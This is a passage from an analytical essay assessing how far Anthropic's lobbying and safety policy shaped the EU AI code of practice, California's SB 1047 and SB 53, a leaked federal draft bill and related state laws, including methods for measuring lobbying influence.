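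The final code kept the requirement. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider is exempt only if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. These exemptions resemble two of Microsoft's three conditions, but the drafters could have arrived at both without Microsoft. The third draft already had an exemption for safe models before Microsoft wrote its April paper. The shortage of evaluators was also an earlier concern, since the first draft included a question about how the code should allow for "the current immaturity of the industry".

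The list of systemic risks is better evidence of successful lobbying. The first draft named six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale illegal discrimination. The second divided risks into a required list and a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration". According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft then used identical wording to ask the drafters to move discrimination to the weaker category. The third draft did so. Torchio and Goodger suggest that discrimination was already optional in the second draft. If so, the companies' requests came too late to have caused the change, but it would be odd for both companies to ask for something already in the draft.

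The drafters gave a different reason for the change. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) reports that the third draft described the optional risks as "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as the EU's data protection regulation. That is a respectable legal argument, and the drafters may have believed it before any company made it. Among the lobbies on the other side, the civil society group CAIDP had asked for "fundamental rights violations at scale" to become a named systemic risk.

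Microsoft was less successful on the risk of manipulation. It argued in April that this risk depends on how a company builds a model into a product, so nobody can measure it in the model alone. The final code still requires every signatory to assess it, along with the risks of cyberattacks, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction.

Requirements also became stricter between drafts. Under the first draft, companies would assess once a year whether their safety plans were adequate and being followed. The second draft changed this to every six months, and Microsoft complained that the reports would take researchers away from safety work. The third draft added an assessment due four weeks after a company told the AI Office about a new model, often before training had finished. Microsoft asked for its removal, and Torchio and Goodger list the adequacy assessments among the provisions missing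 from the final code. Part of what Microsoft got rid of had been added only four months earlier, so comparing only the third draft with the final text would overstate this concession.

Torchio and Goodger count the removal of whistleblower protection among the most notable changes in the final code, yet none of the three papers asked for this. Anthropic's preference for narrower whistleblower rules in SB 1047 doesn't show that it asked for the same thing in Europe a year later.

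### Anthropic's unpublished comments

No comments by Anthropic on any of the drafts appear to be public. The company's announcement that it would sign the code does not mention any changes it had requested. Some participants published their comments, including the trade association ACT (2024), which responded to the first draft. But according to COMMUNIA's *Multi-stakeholder consultation future-proof AI Act* (2024), the AI Office had promised to report the results of the initial consultation only in aggregate, without quoting respondents.

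Without published comments from Anthropic, outsiders cannot compare its requests with the final code, as they can with its letter on SB 1047. They also cannot check whether the company wanted a given change before it appeared, which is the simplest hoop test. Nobody can use the public record to test claims that Anthropic weakened the whistleblower provisions or that it saved external evaluation. Allegations about its private lobbying in Europe rest on other kinds of evidence. The lack of published comments is not evidence that the company had no influence, because it could have made its case in the provider workshops.

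The relevant files exist. In his access request, the researcher Mateus Carvalho asked the Commission to release documents including 354 forms on the first draft and the minutes of five workshops. If the forms include their authors' names, they would allow a much better test than is possible now.

### Comparing texts by computer

Each draft received hundreds of submissions, so coding every request by hand would take months. Political scientists have programs that estimate a lobby's position from the words it uses. A researcher can then check whether a law moved closer to that position between the draft and the final text.

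One such program, Wordscores, starts from reference texts whose positions the researcher already knows. Suppose a strict reference text has a position of 10 and a lenient one a position of 0. If "mandatory" appears eight times per thousand words in the strict text and twice in the lenient one, its score is

(8 × 10 + 2 × 0) / (8 + 2) = 8

If "voluntary" appears once per thousand words in the strict text and nine times in the lenient one, its score is 1. The program scores a new text by averaging the scores of its words. A letter that uses "mandatory" three times and "voluntary" once gets (3 × 8 + 1)/4, or 6.25, if we ignore its other words. The result depends on the choice of reference texts.

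Wordfish does not need reference texts. It assumes that the texts differ along a single dimension and finds the positions that best explain how often each text uses each word. The expected number of times that word j appears in text i is

λᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ)

Here αᵢ adjusts for the length of the text and ψⱼ for how common the word is. θᵢ is the text's position, and βⱼ measures how strongly the word's use depends on that position. The program estimates all four from the word counts. The researcher then has to work out what the dimension means. In comments on the code of practice, it might separate strict from lenient proposals, but it might just as easily separate letters about copyright from letters about safety.

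The political scientist Heike Klüver tested both programs against hand coding in a case study of EU lobbying. The three methods gave highly correlated results, which suggests that the programs can measure interest groups' positions much as a human reader would. The study did not test whether the groups caused the policy to change.

Counting words can also miss a sentence's meaning. "External assessment should be mandatory" and "external assessment should not be mandatory" differ by one very common word. These errors may average out across a long document, but a dispute over a single clause often depends on that one word.

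Text reuse methods look for long runs of words that two documents share, much as plagiarism software does, and are better suited to finding the source of a particular clause. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* accuses Microsoft of ghostwriting an EU rule that keeps data centres' energy use secret, and reports that the company had closely coordinated its position papers with the lobby group DigitalEurope. Copied text is strong evidence that officials used somebody's proposal, but if two lobbies submitted the same sentence, it can't show which of them persuaded the officials.

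Like the comparison of Anthropic's letter with SB 1047, these methods can't separate the influence of lobbies that want the same thing. If the code moves towards a position that two companies share, both appear equally influential, even if one never sent its letter. Google and Microsoft made matching requests on discrimination, so a program could at best credit the two companies jointly.

There are no comments from Anthropic on the drafts to put into such a program. But the company's safety policy is public and older than the code of practice, so researchers can compare the two.

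### From one company's policy to a legal requirement

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each. The company promised to test its models as they grew and to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with their capabilities. ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities and is now called METR, had been promoting such policies to developers, and that month it published its own explanation of what they should contain.

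Other companies followed quickly. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish similar frameworks. Six months later, the first draft of the EU code required a "Safety and Security Framework", and California's SB 53 required something similar in 2025.

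Much of the first draft follows the same pattern as Anthropic's policy. Companies would sort dangerous capabilities into tiers, match each tier with safeguards and state when they would stop developing or releasing a model. The draft even describes "if-then" requirements, under which a given capability triggers a given safeguard. By 2024, however, several companies had policies like this, so the similarity doesn't show which one the draft was based on.

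The first draft suggests that companies collect evidence during training at regular milestones, such as "every four-fold increase in effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests at the same interval, while OpenAI's framework used a twofold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one. The drafters could have chosen four independently, since it is a natural number to pick, but more likely they or their advisers had Anthropic's policy in mind. The interval is only an example in an early draft, however, and even if the drafters borrowed it, that does not show they would have written a weaker code without Anthropic's policy.

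Other parts of the draft point to other sources. It requires at least one tier at which the risk would be "intolerable" without safeguards, which closely follows the Seoul commitments. By the third draft the wording had changed to the more conventional "acceptable" risk, so someone who read only the later versions would miss this link. The third draft also took its security standard from RAND, a research institute.

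The evidence therefore supports Anthropic's statement that the code builds on its policy, if that means the policy was one of several sources. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the code would have lacked such frameworks without Anthropic.

### Who deserves credit for safety frameworks

Anthropic's best claim to credit is that it published its policy first. This showed that a leading developer could accept such commitments and stay in business, and governments could cite the policy when they asked other companies to do the same. ARC Evals could design a policy but had no frontier models to apply it to.

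But the idea did not depend on Anthropic alone. ARC Evals was already promoting it, and OpenAI published its own framework three months after Anthropic's. In October 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on catastrophic risks and said it was developing a policy for them. If Anthropic had published nothing, OpenAI might well have published the first framework, perhaps a few months later and with different details. The British government's request would also have put pressure on companies to publish something.

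The Seoul commitments probably did more than any single company to make the practice common. They brought in companies that had shown little interest in it and gave the drafters a better source to cite. Under the AI Act, the drafters must take international approaches into account, an instruction the first draft mentions twice. A promise that 16 companies from several countries had made to governments fits that description better than one American company's policy. But the commitments themselves drew on policies that companies had already published, so Anthropic is still part of the chain of influence.

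The drafters would have needed something like a safety framework in any case. The AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and its preamble gives "risk-management policies" as an example. Documents setting out how a company manages its risks are also standard in other industries. But EU negotiators agreed the main terms of the Act in December 2023, after Anthropic had published its policy, so even the Act isn't completely independent of company practice.

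In a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) studied how far the code followed existing practice. For each safety and security measure in the third draft, they searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and reports on individual models, for relevant passages. They found such passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

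On one reading, Anthropic has influenced AI law most through its safety policy. Its letter on SB 1047 helped change a bill that never took effect, while versions of its policy are now part of the EU code and California law. Other companies had already copied the practice, so legislators could require it without being told it was impossible. Anthropic's example may also have influenced what legislators in several places thought a safety law should look like.

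The rules may instead have only written down what companies were already doing. If five or more developers had already published something on most of the measures, the code may have barely changed their behaviour, whoever inspired it. A critic could also argue that the example held regulation back, because legislators who start from a company's own policy may let companies keep setting their own risk thresholds, as SB 53 does.

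The Oxford results don't show which of these readings is right. Stelling and colleagues compared the code with company documents as they stood in 2025, after more than a year of companies copying one another and making promises to governments. By then, one would expect the practices to be widespread whether Anthropic's example had been very influential or the whole industry had been moving in that direction anyway. A relevant passage is weak evidence of a commitment, since a company can mention outside testing without promising to allow it. The researchers also say that their comparison does not indicate legal compliance.

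The second reading also understates what the rules add. Microsoft already had a safety framework when it asked the drafters to make external assessment optional, so the companies' existing practice fell short of what the code demanded. Companies can abandon a voluntary policy at any time, while a signatory to the code has to answer to the Commission. In 2026, a Commission spokesman cited Anthropic's commitment to the code when discussing talks with the company about its models, including cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*.

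Anthropic's example probably led to safety frameworks sooner and shaped some of their details, but the EU would probably have required a document of this kind anyway. The case for a larger effect depends on how much those early months mattered. If no company had had a policy to show by the Seoul summit, governments might have settled for a vaguer promise, and the code's drafters would have had much less to build on.

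## What insiders and leaked documents add

Bills, letters and votes don't record the private conversations in which lobbyists persuade legislators. Since late 2025, several people, including Dario Amodei and a critic citing unnamed sources, have described Anthropic's part in those conversations. In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress.

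### Asking participants who mattered

A researcher can measure attributed influence by asking organisations to rate their own influence, or by asking each one which others were influential and counting the mentions. Both methods let the researcher ask about causes, which preference attainment does not. A legislator may remember settling on an amendment before a company's letter arrived, which comparing the texts would not reveal.

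But legislators and advocates, like lobbyists, have interests that can bias their accounts. Legislators flatter allies whose support they need, and advocates who lose a provision may exaggerate a powerful company's role because blaming it is easier than admitting their own misjudgment. Even honest witnesses can credit only the lobbying they know about, so an aide who met with Anthropic but missed the meeting with the Chamber of Commerce will tend to credit Anthropic.

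Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, compared self-perceived influence, reputation and preference attainment in Swiss energy policy. They invited 680 organisations to a survey, and 312 gave usable answers. Each rated its own influence on a six-point scale and listed the organisations it considered influential. The researchers measured reputation by counting these mentions, excluding self-mentions. To measure preference attainment, they checked whether parliament had chosen each organisation's preferred answers to 44 questions from official consultations on two bills.

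The three measures gave quite different results for who had influence. The two based on perceptions overlapped somewhat, but preference attainment seemed to measure something else. Organisations with bigger political budgets rated themselves as more influential, and others named them more often, but they were less likely to get what they had asked for. This doesn't mean that money is a handicap, because rich organisations may fight over the most contested questions. They may also prevent outcomes even worse for them, but preference attainment still counts those cases as defeats.

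As Oeri and colleagues warn, judging influence by reputation can give too much weight to visible lobbying. Anthropic's letters and endorsements made headlines, so it would probably score well in a survey about SB 1047 or SB 53 regardless of what it achieved. A better survey would ask about particular amendments, but years of public argument may have changed what people remember.

The available testimony is much less systematic because it comes from people who chose to speak. A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest. For example, Mikhail Samin, one of Anthropic's harshest critics, concedes that the company's August 2024 letter to Newsom helped SB 1047 more than silence would have.

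### Samin's allegations

In November 2025, Samin published a post arguing that Anthropic was untrustworthy. He claimed that the company had worked hard to weaken SB 1047, had tried to kill it, and had behaved better than its rivals only because its own staff pressured it. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders first told employees that a "patchwork" of state laws would be terrible and that only federal legislation deserved support. According to Samin, they softened their position after employees objected but kept working against the bill in private. He attributed much of this to unnamed people. He wrote that he had reviewed supporting documents in some cases, but he did not publish them.

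A commenter rated the three claims "complicated, false, and false" but cited no documents or witnesses. The commenter thought Anthropic had tried to replace a strong bill that could not become law with a weaker one that could. Another reader asked how the company could have been so sure the strong bill would fail, and whether strong support from a leading developer would not have improved its chances. The only answer was that politics at this level takes expertise and a lot of context.

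Samin's post also covered Anthropic's lobbying in Europe and Washington. The table grades its main claims by their public support.

| Claim | Published document | Named witness | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic tried to weaken SB 1047 | Its July 2024 letter | Amodei, who says the aim was a bill that could pass | Well supported |
| It tried to kill SB 1047 | The letter, but it does not show this intention | None | Weak |
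| Staff pressure softened its position | None | None | Unsupported |
| It opposed customer checks to protect Amazon, an investor | The letter shows the opposition but not the motive | None | Motive unsupported |
| It privately opposed mandatory safety frameworks in Europe | None | None | Unsupported |
| It planned with other developers to weaken or kill the EU code | None | None | Unsupported |
| Jack Clark asked a congressman in December 2024 to back federal preemption of state AI laws | None | None | Unsupported |

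The public evidence for the second claim is that Anthropic's proposed amendments touched on the subjects of many committees, which could have given each of them another chance to stop the bill. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, called this "a cynical procedural move". But sincere proposals to change the bill's enforcement, labour rules and state agencies would also have touched on many committees' subjects. Legislators adopted about half of what Anthropic asked for, and the bill still passed both houses that August.

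The claim about staff pressure matters for judging whether to trust Anthropic's leaders, but it has little bearing on the company's counterfactual influence, because a letter has the same effect on a legislator whether the chief executive wanted to send it or employees talked him into it. Samin also alleged that Anthropic's opposition had made some like-minded organisations less willing to spend money supporting SB 1047. That would matter more, since it would be a real effect that doesn't show in the bill's text, but Samin named none of these organisations, and none seems to have confirmed it.

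The European allegations come from unnamed policymakers and nonprofit staff, who told Samin that Anthropic had argued against mandatory safety frameworks in the same terms as OpenAI. This partly fits the company's public position in California, where it accepted a duty to publish a safety plan but did not want the state to dictate the plan's contents. An official who heard the same argument in Brussels might have described it as opposition to mandatory frameworks.

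The allegation about the EU code is weaker. Samin reported that in May 2025 someone told members of Anthropic's board, and of a trust that appoints some of its directors, about a concern that the company planned to work with its competitors against the code. Even if that message became public, it would show only that somebody was worried. Anthropic signed the code two months later, but it could still have tried to weaken it first.

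### Amodei's account of SB 1047

In early December 2026, Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a long X post replying to an advocate of AI regulation. A full Chinese translation appears in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026).

Amodei wrote that the original SB 1047 never had a chance of becoming law. He thought it needed at least one large AI company to be neutral or supportive, and all of them hated it. (He did not count Anthropic as large at the time.) He spent several hours a day for some weeks studying the bill and asking other companies about their concerns. He then drafted several alternative versions, discussed them with Wiener and his staff, and wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. He also tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition and thinks he nearly succeeded, but they decided the amended bill was still too strict. After sending his cautiously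 favourable letter, he phoned Newsom to repeat its message.

Amodei is a named witness to events he took part in, so his account is better evidence than the anonymous reply to Samin, though he is also defending his own conduct. Wiener, Newsom and the other companies could confirm or deny most of what he says. Samin argued that the August letter could not count as support because the governor's staff sort letters by subject line, and this one's did not say "support". That criticism matters less if the phone call happened, because Newsom would have heard from Amodei directly.

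The account also complicates the comparison between Anthropic's 15 requests and the amendments. If Amodei discussed his alternatives with Wiener's staff before sending the July letter, Anthropic could have influenced the bill before then. Wiener's June promise to restructure enforcement might have been a response to the company, though Amodei gives no dates for these discussions. And if he gathered other companies' concerns before writing, some of the requests that only Anthropic made in public may have come from them. The customer checks are an obvious candidate, since they would have applied to cloud providers such as Amazon. That would make Samin's claim about the motive more plausible, though it would not prove it.

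The main disagreement is whether the stronger bill could have become law. Newsom vetoed the amended version, so he probably would have vetoed a stricter one. If so, Anthropic's amendments had no effect on California's protections in 2024. But Newsom said he objected to which models the bill covered, so his veto doesn't show that he found the bill too strict. The Senate had also passed the bill easily before Anthropic's letter, so the original version's chances depended mostly on the Assembly and the governor.

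Amodei also thinks safety advocates unintentionally helped create the coalition that fought AI regulation in 2025 and 2026 by pushing too strong a bill and making it a partisan cause on social media. This would be a large effect, but he offers no evidence that the coalition would have been weaker if advocates had started with a milder bill.

### The credit Amodei claims for later laws

In October 2026, Amodei replied to a critical post by Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, who had previously worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors. Mowshowitz reprinted the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei claimed that Anthropic had "played a key role in SB53 (and other state laws)" and had argued for a stronger version of SB 53. He also wrote that many others were involved and that Anthropic was "not the limiting factor in the strength of the bill".

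In his December post, Amodei added that Anthropic had earlier written a stronger draft, which became one of the inputs to SB 53. Wiener then had to compromise, he wrote, so that at least one other large AI company could support the bill or stay neutral. Amodei did not name that company or say which provisions Wiener gave up.

This fits the committee staff's explanation of the cuts and OpenAI's letter to Newsom, and it could explain why the audits disappeared. But Amodei had argued publicly in 2025 that state laws should focus narrowly on transparency, which is hard to reconcile with pressing for much more in private. Still, a draft could have been stronger than SB 53 while dealing only with transparency. If Anthropic published the draft and its date, others could check what it contained and how much of it ended up in the bill.

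Amodei claims, conveniently, that Anthropic mattered to the law's success and that other people were responsible for its weaknesses. Samin does the reverse, blaming Anthropic for weakening SB 1047 and crediting its employees for whatever the company did well. Either account could be right, since a company can help a bill pass without having caused the cuts to it. But a lobbyist and an opponent would probably give these same answers even if neither knew exactly what Anthropic had changed.

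In December, Amodei made a bigger claim about Illinois, where he thinks Anthropic played a key role in passing the strongest AI law in the country. The law requires third-party safety audits. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill before the legislature passed it in May 2026. If Amodei is right that such bills need a large company other than Anthropic to accept them, OpenAI's support may have mattered more than Anthropic's. Anthropic could still have persuaded OpenAI to support the bill or helped write the audit rules, but Amodei doesn't claim either in his post.

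He also wrote that SB 53's success had allowed Anthropic to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. This is mostly a claim about Anthropic's effort rather than its influence. The Massachusetts bill is the most useful for measuring influence, because Anthropic disagrees with other large companies about it. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a proposal in the state senate that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. If it passes over Google's and OpenAI's objections, their support can't be the reason, though safety groups and legislators will still have a claim to credit.

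### The leaked federal bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had quietly given members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Politico had three unnamed sources but, unlike Samin, also had the document, and an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed it was genuine.

The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider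 how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public.

Independent evaluators would examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and the evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. The draft would also preempt, or override, some state AI laws. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the new Illinois law among them. Anthropic was therefore proposing that federal rules replace two laws for which Amodei claims the company deserves credit.

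Some of those federal rules closely resemble SB 53. *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026) reports that developers would have to write safety frameworks, publish transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had taken the draft's risk thresholds directly from California law.

Anthropic and California influenced each other. Anthropic asked for the 15-day deadline before SB 53 included it. The figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries came from California legislators, and Anthropic then copied it. The $500 million revenue threshold seems to have come from California too. After legislators raised Anthropic's proposed $100 million to $500 million, the company's 2026 policy proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, also used $500 million in AI revenue as one of its tests, as 陈 reports. A researcher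 who saw only the framework and a later law with the same figure could easily credit Anthropic with a number it had borrowed from California.

### The backlash and Anthropic's explanations

Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim judged Anthropic's draft much weaker, mainly because it set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and made dangerous models very hard to block. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that courts would have to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. Hashim did think Anthropic's draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways,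 including its rules on developers' security and on models that escape containment.

Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive. Its explanation of the draft changed over the following weeks:

| When | Who | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 16 | A spokesperson | The draft represents the Advanced AI Framework, and Congress should act on these "sensible policies" |
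| By October 20 | Cimino | It translates the framework into legal language for a few congressional offices, but parts need improvement |
| Early December | Amodei | It was a quick attempt and not even a first draft of a full bill; he had not read it, and its preemption was too broad |

In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino wrote that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and come only with a very strong federal standard. The draft left states in charge of matters such as child protection and whistleblowing, but he promised to make their role clearer. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had called its wording on preemption "not precise enough".

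These three explanations are compatible, since a company can believe in a set of policies, draft them badly and learn from the criticism. But the later ones make the draft sound less important, and Anthropic offered them only after the draft had become an embarrassment. If Congress had quickly passed the text to wide approval, the company would probably not have described it as a rushed attempt that its chief executive had never read. People can also change their accounts of who influenced a bill once they know how it turned out.

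Amodei's concession about preemption is still fairly credible because it goes against his interest. It also undercuts his claim in the same post that there is no difference between what Anthropic advocates in private and what it publishes. The leaked draft is a rare chance to check that claim, and by the company's own account, the draft's wording on preemption did not match the public framework. Cimino and Amodei both call the mismatch a drafting failure. One document isn't enough to tell whether that is true or whether the company usually asks for more in private.

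The draft also bears on Samin's claim that Clark lobbied for preemption in December 2024. Cimino wrote that since 2024 Anthropic had accepted preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. It is therefore plausible that Clark discussed preemption with a congressman, but neither the draft nor Cimino's statement shows what Clark asked for. Samin identified the congressman as Obernolte, whose FRONTIER Act would also override state laws. That provision isn't good evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill, since much of the technology industry wanted preemption too.

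Critics attributed the draft to Anthropic's interests. The government had already held back one of its models, Fable 5, in what Mowshowitz calls a "terrible ad hoc fashion", so the company had a direct reason to want courts involved. Amodei answered the general charge of self-interest in December. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax because nobody makes it follow a rigorous process, while one that has to justify itself to a court will be more careful. Mowshowitz objects that some AI disasters can't be undone, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. Both men could be right about how agencies usually behave and still disagree about how much delay is acceptable in an emergency.

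### Checking the draft against a future law

The leaked draft records what Anthropic asked for before anyone knew the outcome, unlike testimony given after a law passes. The company can't revise that list to add provisions Congress adopted or drop ones that proved unpopular. If Congress passes a law on frontier AI, researchers can compare it with the draft clause by clause, much as they can with the company's public letter on SB 1047.

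Some clauses would be much better evidence of influence than others:

| Provision in the draft | Other sources | If it appears in a federal law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | California law | Little evidence of Anthropic's influence |
| Incident reports within 15 days | SB 53 | Little evidence |
| Independent evaluators | FRONTIER Act, Illinois law | Little evidence |
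| Evaluators who certify themselves | Not in the FRONTIER Act | Some evidence |
| States barred from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Not in the FRONTIER Act | Some evidence |
| A court that decides "without deference" and weighs the harm of blocking a model | No obvious earlier source | Strong evidence, if the wording is close |

Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the draft shaped the law. A 15-day deadline might have a 90% chance of appearing if it did and a 60% chance if it did not. By Bayes' rule, finding one would raise the researcher's estimate only to 39%. The unusual instructions to the court might have a 30% chance of appearing if the draft shaped the law and a 2% chance otherwise, so finding them would raise the estimate from 30% to 87%. These inputs are guesses, but the instructions would be stronger evidence than the deadline under any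 reasonable guesses.

The draft is an imperfect record of what Anthropic wanted. Amodei says congressional offices had asked for legal text, and Cimino noted that some members are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't also restrain regulation. The preemption clause may therefore partly reflect what Anthropic thought those members wanted. Mowshowitz reads the draft as showing which compromises the company would accept, not its ideal law. Even on that reading, Anthropic was willing in autumn 2026 to offer Congress broad preemption.

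The leak may also change the outcome researchers hope to explain. Other lobbies can now copy Anthropic's wording, and legislators may avoid a clause because its origin has become embarrassing. Anthropic has promised to revise the preemption language, so researchers will need every version of the draft, with dates, to tell what the company asked for and when.

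## Comparing bills that Anthropic backed, half-backed and criticised

If Anthropic's support matters, bills it backs should do better than bills it doesn't. Two bills by the same legislator fit this expectation. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, became law, while SB 1047, which it had only half-backed, did not. Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53* called the endorsement a "rare and major win" for SB 53. Two bills are too few to establish a rule, so the table adds four more measures, with their status in early December 2026.

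| Measure | Anthropic | Other developers | Governor or legislature beforehand | Strength of the text | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Asked for amendments, then gave qualified approval | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Elon Musk of xAI for | Both houses in favour; Newsom worried about innovation | Strong: audits, court orders, a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Newsom vetoed it |
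| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Endorsed it | OpenAI wanted federal or EU compliance to count instead; Google took no public position | Newsom had commissioned the report behind it | Light: published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Newsom signed it |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Criticised it without an official position; supported it once signed | Trade groups wanted a veto | Both houses in favour; Governor Kathy Hochul wanted California's text | Fairly strong as passed, light as signed | Hochul signed it after obtaining changes |
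| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Supported it | OpenAI for; the trade group TechNet objected to the audits | Both parties in favour; Governor JB Pritzker promised to sign | Medium: similar to SB 53, plus annual audits | Pritzker signed it |
| Proposal for independent evaluators (Massachusetts, 2026) | Supports it | OpenAI and Google against | Senate in favour; missing from the House's bill and Governor Maura Healey's | Fairly strong: audits, plus outside evaluations every 120 days | Undecided |
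| Moratorium on state AI laws (Congress, 2025) | Opposed it | Meta, Google and Microsoft for | The House had passed it; senators of both parties objected | Would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years | The Senate removed it |

### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 reached Newsom with large legislative majorities, but most of the AI industry opposed it, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Friedland (2024), in a newsletter from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote that observers also attributed Newsom's veto to lobbying by venture capital firms and to prominent members of California's congressional delegation. The best known of these members was former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who shared OpenAI's concern that the bill could stifle innovation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major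 tech bills*.

The supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Hollywood figures such as Mark Hamill. No leading AI developer asked Newsom to sign the bill without reservation. Musk wrote on X that California should "probably" pass it, and Anthropic sent only its cautiously favourable August letter.

The opponents had money and access, but it is hard to tell what effect these had. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying California's government in the first half of 2024, but that covered dozens of other policies too. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall. Yet in the month of the veto, he also signed a law against "addictive feeds" for children, despite opposition from the industry's trade groups.

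Newsom described himself as torn over SB 1047. Backstage at a conference in September, he listened to two leaders in the field argue about the bill and wondered whether to sign it. Days before he vetoed it, he told an interviewer that it had "created its own weather system". He said the decision on such a bill depends on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they are.

Newsom gave different reasons in his veto message. He said the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules didn't depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. But he rejected the view that California should leave the matter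 to the federal government, and agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, found the complaint about smaller models absurd. Newsom had warned weeks earlier of the bill's "chilling effect", and extending it to smaller companies would have made him less likely to sign. Mowshowitz suspected that the real reason was concern for the industry, successful lobbying or Newsom's presidential ambitions. Newsom signed SB 53 the following year although it shared the features he had objected to, which gives this suspicion some support.

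### Whether a firm endorsement could have saved the bill

The best argument that a firm endorsement could have prevented the veto starts with Newsom's remark about the last caller. Amodei says he phoned the governor and repeated the message of a cautious letter. A governor who feared hurting the industry could have made more use of a San Francisco developer that told him to sign than of one that was unsure. A firm endorsement might also have made it easier for other companies to soften their opposition, which Amodei thinks he had nearly persuaded some of them to do. And if the stated reasons for the veto were not the real ones, the main obstacle was probably industry opposition, which a developer's endorsement is best suited to reduce.

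On the other side, Anthropic was still a small company next to Google and Meta, and its endorsement would not have answered Pelosi's objections. Newsom also seems to have had an alternative ready. On the day of the veto he announced that Fei-Fei Li and two other experts would help the state develop its own safeguards, and recruiting such people usually takes more than an evening. His veto message doesn't mention any attempt to get a version he could sign, whereas when he vetoed a bill on driverless trucks that same weekend, he said he had offered its backers several amendments.

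Musk's support made no visible difference either, but this is a poor test because he and Newsom had fallen out. Friedland's newsletter is more useful because it listed Anthropic among the developers that supported the bill because of the amendments, so at least some informed observers had already read the hedged letter as an endorsement. If Newsom's staff did too, removing the hedges would have added little.

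The case against seems stronger. Newsom made the remark before announcing his decision, and he may have wanted to sound undecided even if he had already made up his mind. Even if he meant it literally, any persuasive caller could have changed his decision, including an opponent phoning after Amodei. A firm endorsement would probably have improved the bill's chances, but a veto would still have been more likely.

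### New York's RAISE Act

By contrast, Anthropic criticised the RAISE Act, and a governor signed it. Its sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, had learned from SB 1047. The National Law Review pointed out that their bill did not require a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. Encode, which campaigned for the bill, stressed that it created no new regulator and did not make developers liable for misuse of models that others had derived from theirs.

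The bill was still stricter than the final SB 53. It would have required developers to write and follow safety protocols, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines for repeat offences could have reached $30 million. The New York State Senate (2025) announced on June 12 that it had passed the bill, and the Assembly also passed it.

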